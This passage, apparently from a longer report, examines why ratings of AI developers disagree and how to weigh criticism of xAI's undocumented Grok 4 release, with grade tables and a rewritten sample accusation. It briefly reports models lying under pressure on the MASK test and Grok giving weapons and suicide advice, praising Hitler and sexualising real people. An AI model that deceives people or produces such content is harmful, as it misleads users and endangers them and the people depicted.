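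| Scope: raters cover different things | 38% | Including lobbying or leaving it out | Grading only safety frameworks, or military use as well |
| Weights: raters value the same things differently | 6% | Counting labour practices more than lobbying | Making current harms a sixth of the score or half of it |

Scope probably explains much of the difference between the two best-known ratings of AI developers. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute ranked five large American developers, from best to worst, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. SaferAI's study of safety frameworks that year ranked them Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. SaferAI scored only the frameworks, and Meta's was relatively good, while the institute also graded Meta's conduct in five other domains. Timing may also have contributed, because xAI published its final framework in August, after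 the institute's ranking.

Two raters can disagree about a company because they measure different things under similar names. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, and it places Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon together in the middle. It suggests that these companies want to avoid a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. But the Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and Meta a D+. The institute's indicators include lobbying and the endorsement of an open letter, so a company can disclose as much as its rivals and still get a lower grade.

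Nobody has broken down the disagreement between AI ratings in this way, and a handful of companies would be too few to do it reliably. But the small share of disagreement due to weights is consistent with the AI Safety Index, where the same three companies come top under any choice of weights. Anyone trying to explain why two ratings differ should probably first check what each rater measured.

Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others. This may be because agencies usually assign each analyst a set of companies, not a set of topics. The Future of Life Institute avoids that arrangement by asking each reviewer to grade all the companies in a domain. But a reviewer who grades several domains may still carry an impression of xAI or Anthropic from one to the next. The institute could check for this by testing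 whether a company's grades in different domains are more alike when they come from one reviewer than when they come from different reviewers.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores contain useful information even though rating agencies disagree. They oppose forcing agencies to use one standard, because that would lock in an imperfect measure and companies would learn to manipulate it.

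### When agreement means less than it seems

Agreement between raters can also mislead, because they often rely on the same evidence. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence and AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative helped with its analysis of whistleblowing policies. If one of these groups has misread a document, its mistake can reappear in the institute's grades and look like confirmation.

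Suppose two ratings are each wrong about a company 20 per cent of the time. Both will be wrong in 4 per cent of cases if their errors are independent, but in about 11 per cent if half of each rating's errors come from the same misleading document.

News coverage can make one assessment look like several. When Axios reports that xAI received a failing grade and a columnist then cites Axios, a reader may count the original grade, the article and the column as three separate assessments. The reader can check by tracing each claim to the person who first examined the evidence.

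### Critics with something to gain

Many of the people who know most about AI companies also have a stake in how those companies are judged. A litigant wants damages or a court order and will select the facts that help to get it. Musk has sued OpenAI and also competes with it. An investor may profit from a company's rise or fall. Governments are meant to be neutral regulators, but they are also customers, as the Pentagon was when it told a court how much it needed Grok.

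Campaigners need attention, and a grade of F is better than a paragraph of qualifications at creating the "reputational pressure" that the Future of Life Institute (2026) wants. This is a reason to read the institute's evidence before repeating the grade, but not to distrust that evidence, most of which anyone can look up.

Dependence creates the opposite bias. Companies pay the agencies that rate their debt, while investors pay ESG agencies, as Berg and colleagues point out. An AI rater that relied on developers for money or access to models would have a reason to judge them leniently. Rivals can become dependent too. By May 2026 Anthropic was renting xAI's data centres, which gave it a reason to say less about xAI's faults. Observers rarely notice this kind of conflict because it leads people to withhold criticism.

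### What rivals said about Grok 4

In July 2025, researchers at two of xAI's competitors publicly criticised its safety practices. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its customers, gives the model's release date as 9 July. xAI published no system card with the model. At a summit in Seoul the year before, the company had committed to being transparent about its risk assessments, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025).

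Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing documentation "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but gave no results. Al-Sibai quotes all three in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*.

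xAI published xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, 42 days after the release. Together with Microsoft's own tests, it makes it possible to check much of what the critics alleged:

| Allegation | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| xAI had published no system card or safety results | True until 20 August |
| Grok offered advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods | Microsoft found a higher risk of harmful content than in other models it offered, which supports the general complaint but not each example |
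| It was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training | True in July; the card mentions safety training but does not say when it took place |
| Unlike its rivals, xAI did nothing to assess safety before release and document the findings | It documented nothing publicly; whether it ran tests is disputed |

The card also made the missing documentation seem more serious. Grok 4 correctly answered 60 to 71 per cent of the questions on a test of practical virology, depending on the version, compared with 22 per cent for human experts. xAI called the model's biology skills its "area of highest concern". It judged the overall risk low, citing filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. But the card describes the versions on sale in August, so it does not show which filters or tests xAI had in July.

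Barak and Marks were therefore right about the main fact and had good reason to be alarmed. Marks's word "reckless" is harder to support, because it requires that xAI knew of a serious risk. Hendrycks's defence of xAI helps Marks's case, because if xAI had tested Grok 4 before its release, it probably knew how much virology the model could do, and would need to show that it had adequate safeguards. If it had run no tests, "negligent" would be the better word.

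The critics' employers stood to gain customers and recruits from xAI's embarrassment. Anthropic had a further interest, since its case for staying at the frontier depends on having less careful competitors. Comments in Fortune (2026) describe fear of "less responsible" competitors as one reason companies keep building. But these interests could not affect whether a system card existed, which anyone could check. Rivals were also unusually good judges of whether publishing one was feasible, because they had published their own.

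Self-interested critics are more likely to be selective about which real faults they mention than to invent faults. An observer who heard only from OpenAI and Anthropic might hear many true criticisms of xAI but few of OpenAI or Anthropic. The remedy is to ask xAI's staff about those two companies as well, and to check their answers as carefully as the others'.

Outcome bias may also have influenced the timing of the criticism. Nolan notes that xAI had released earlier versions of Grok without publishing safety tests too. The criticism came in July, just after one of those versions had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on a public website. That scandal gave people a reason to look at xAI's testing, but the missing documents would have been just as serious without it.

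### Whether hypocrisy disqualifies a critic

xAI could have answered that OpenAI was in no position to complain. OpenAI and Google had both released models before publishing the system cards, and Marks conceded that they had "issues" of their own.

Hypocritical critics can lose their standing, meaning their right to demand an answer, but their hypocrisy doesn't make what they say false. A smoker who says that smoking causes cancer is still right. xAI might fairly have refused to explain itself to OpenAI until OpenAI explained its own delays. But it would still have owed an explanation to the public, whose safety was at stake and who had broken no promise about system cards.

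It is also unclear whether Barak and Marks were hypocrites. Neither is known to have decided when their employers published anything. An employee who objects to a practice at a rival and raises the same objection at work is being consistent, even if the employer ignores it.

Hypocrisy is more relevant when the standard is what other companies do. If several leading developers publish their safety results late, lateness alone does not put xAI below its peers, and a critic has to rely on the length of the delay or on xAI's own promise. In July the contrast was sharp because xAI, unlike the others, had published nothing. After 20 August xAI differed from them mostly in timing and quality.

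In September 2026, the critics' own employers faced the same charge when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and called on other staff to rethink their work, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). If Coxon is right, that doesn't clear xAI, because three companies can be irresponsible at once. A rule that only blameless people may criticise would also exclude most of those who know how frontier models are made.

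Swapping the developers' names is a simple way to check for a double standard. Someone who condemned xAI for going 42 days without a system card should be able to say how long a delay they would accept from Anthropic.

### Whether public criticism changes conduct

The clearest success came from journalists. By July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the AI Safety Index to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after the press had exposed its restrictive non-disparagement terms (Future of Life Institute, 2025). OpenAI also released most former employees from those terms, a change in conduct that allowed people who had been afraid to speak to do so.

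The effect of criticism is less clear in the Grok 4 case, where the law may have had more influence. xAI published a risk management framework on the same day as the model card, about five weeks after its rivals complained. By 19 September, it also had a card for a faster and cheaper model, which xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says the company tested before release. But European duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply on 2 August, and the Grok 4 card refers to customers in the EU. xAI's next framework, dated 30 December (xAI, 2025), states that it complies with a California law that took effect two days later.

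xAI's written policies also seem to have improved faster than its practice. In its August framework, xAI (2025) described measurable limits on risk, including that a model should lie in less than half of cases on MASK, a test that pressures models to make statements they have indicated are false. Grok 4 scored 43 per cent. About a week after the framework, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. It argued that the result mattered less because people would not use that model as a general assistant, but the framework contained no such exception. xAI published its December framework just as Grok was beginning to produce sexualised images of real people.

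xAI has kept publishing cards. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, child safety and self-harm, among other dangers. It describes its primary purpose as showing what the model can do, and gives that subject about 21 pages, compared with a dozen for safety. This is much better than publishing nothing, though the AI Safety Index's reviewers still found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company in mid-2026.

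Grades across the industry give similarly mixed evidence. Seven companies appear in the institute's indexes of both July 2025 and July 2026:

| Developer | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
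| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

Six of the seven improved, but the average rose only from 1.40 to 1.47 out of 4.3. The indicators changed in the meantime, so even this rise is uncertain. Over roughly the same period, the developers with the best grades weakened their pause pledges. The institute found that companies were publishing fuller frameworks with "weak teeth" as legal deadlines approached.

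Improvements in disclosure can also be temporary. Average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Companies that prepared their own reports and worked closely with the index's researchers scored much higher, so a good score partly reflects effort spent on the index. Changes in which companies and questions the index covered may explain some of the rise and fall.

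A low grade may discourage a company from cooperating. Cumming (2025) celebrated it as a win for transparency that five companies took part in the institute's survey. xAI, which got a D in that edition, did not answer the next survey. The grade may not have been the reason, but a company that expects to score badly whatever it says has little reason to take part.

Criticism seems to work best when critics ask for something specific and easy to provide, such as a missing document. There is much less evidence that it can make a company give up revenue or delay a model. Still, documents can make later criticism more accurate. Without the August model card, outsiders would not have known how well Grok 4 did on xAI's virology tests.

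The institute could test the effect of its grades by assessing ten practices at each company and publishing the results for only five, chosen at random. If the published practices improved more over the following year than the unpublished ones, public grading would be the likely reason. The ten should include some practices that cost money, such as the number of safety staff or the time allowed for outside testing, to show whether companies change their conduct as well as their documents.

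### A sample accusation, rewritten

A typical accusation might be: "xAI is a reckless company that doesn't care about safety." It names no standard or particular conduct, gives no evidence and sounds completely certain. A version that others could check would be:

> "xAI almost certainly broke its Seoul commitment to be open about risk, and fell below its main rivals' practice, when it released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published no safety results until 20 August. The delay mattered because the model later scored about three times as well as human experts on a virology test. I think there is about a 75 per cent chance that xAI was also negligent about its safeguards at launch, since a rival's researcher reported that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and Microsoft found it riskier than other models. I don't know whether xAI was reckless, because it has not shown what its tests had found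 by July. It could help settle this by publishing the dated results."
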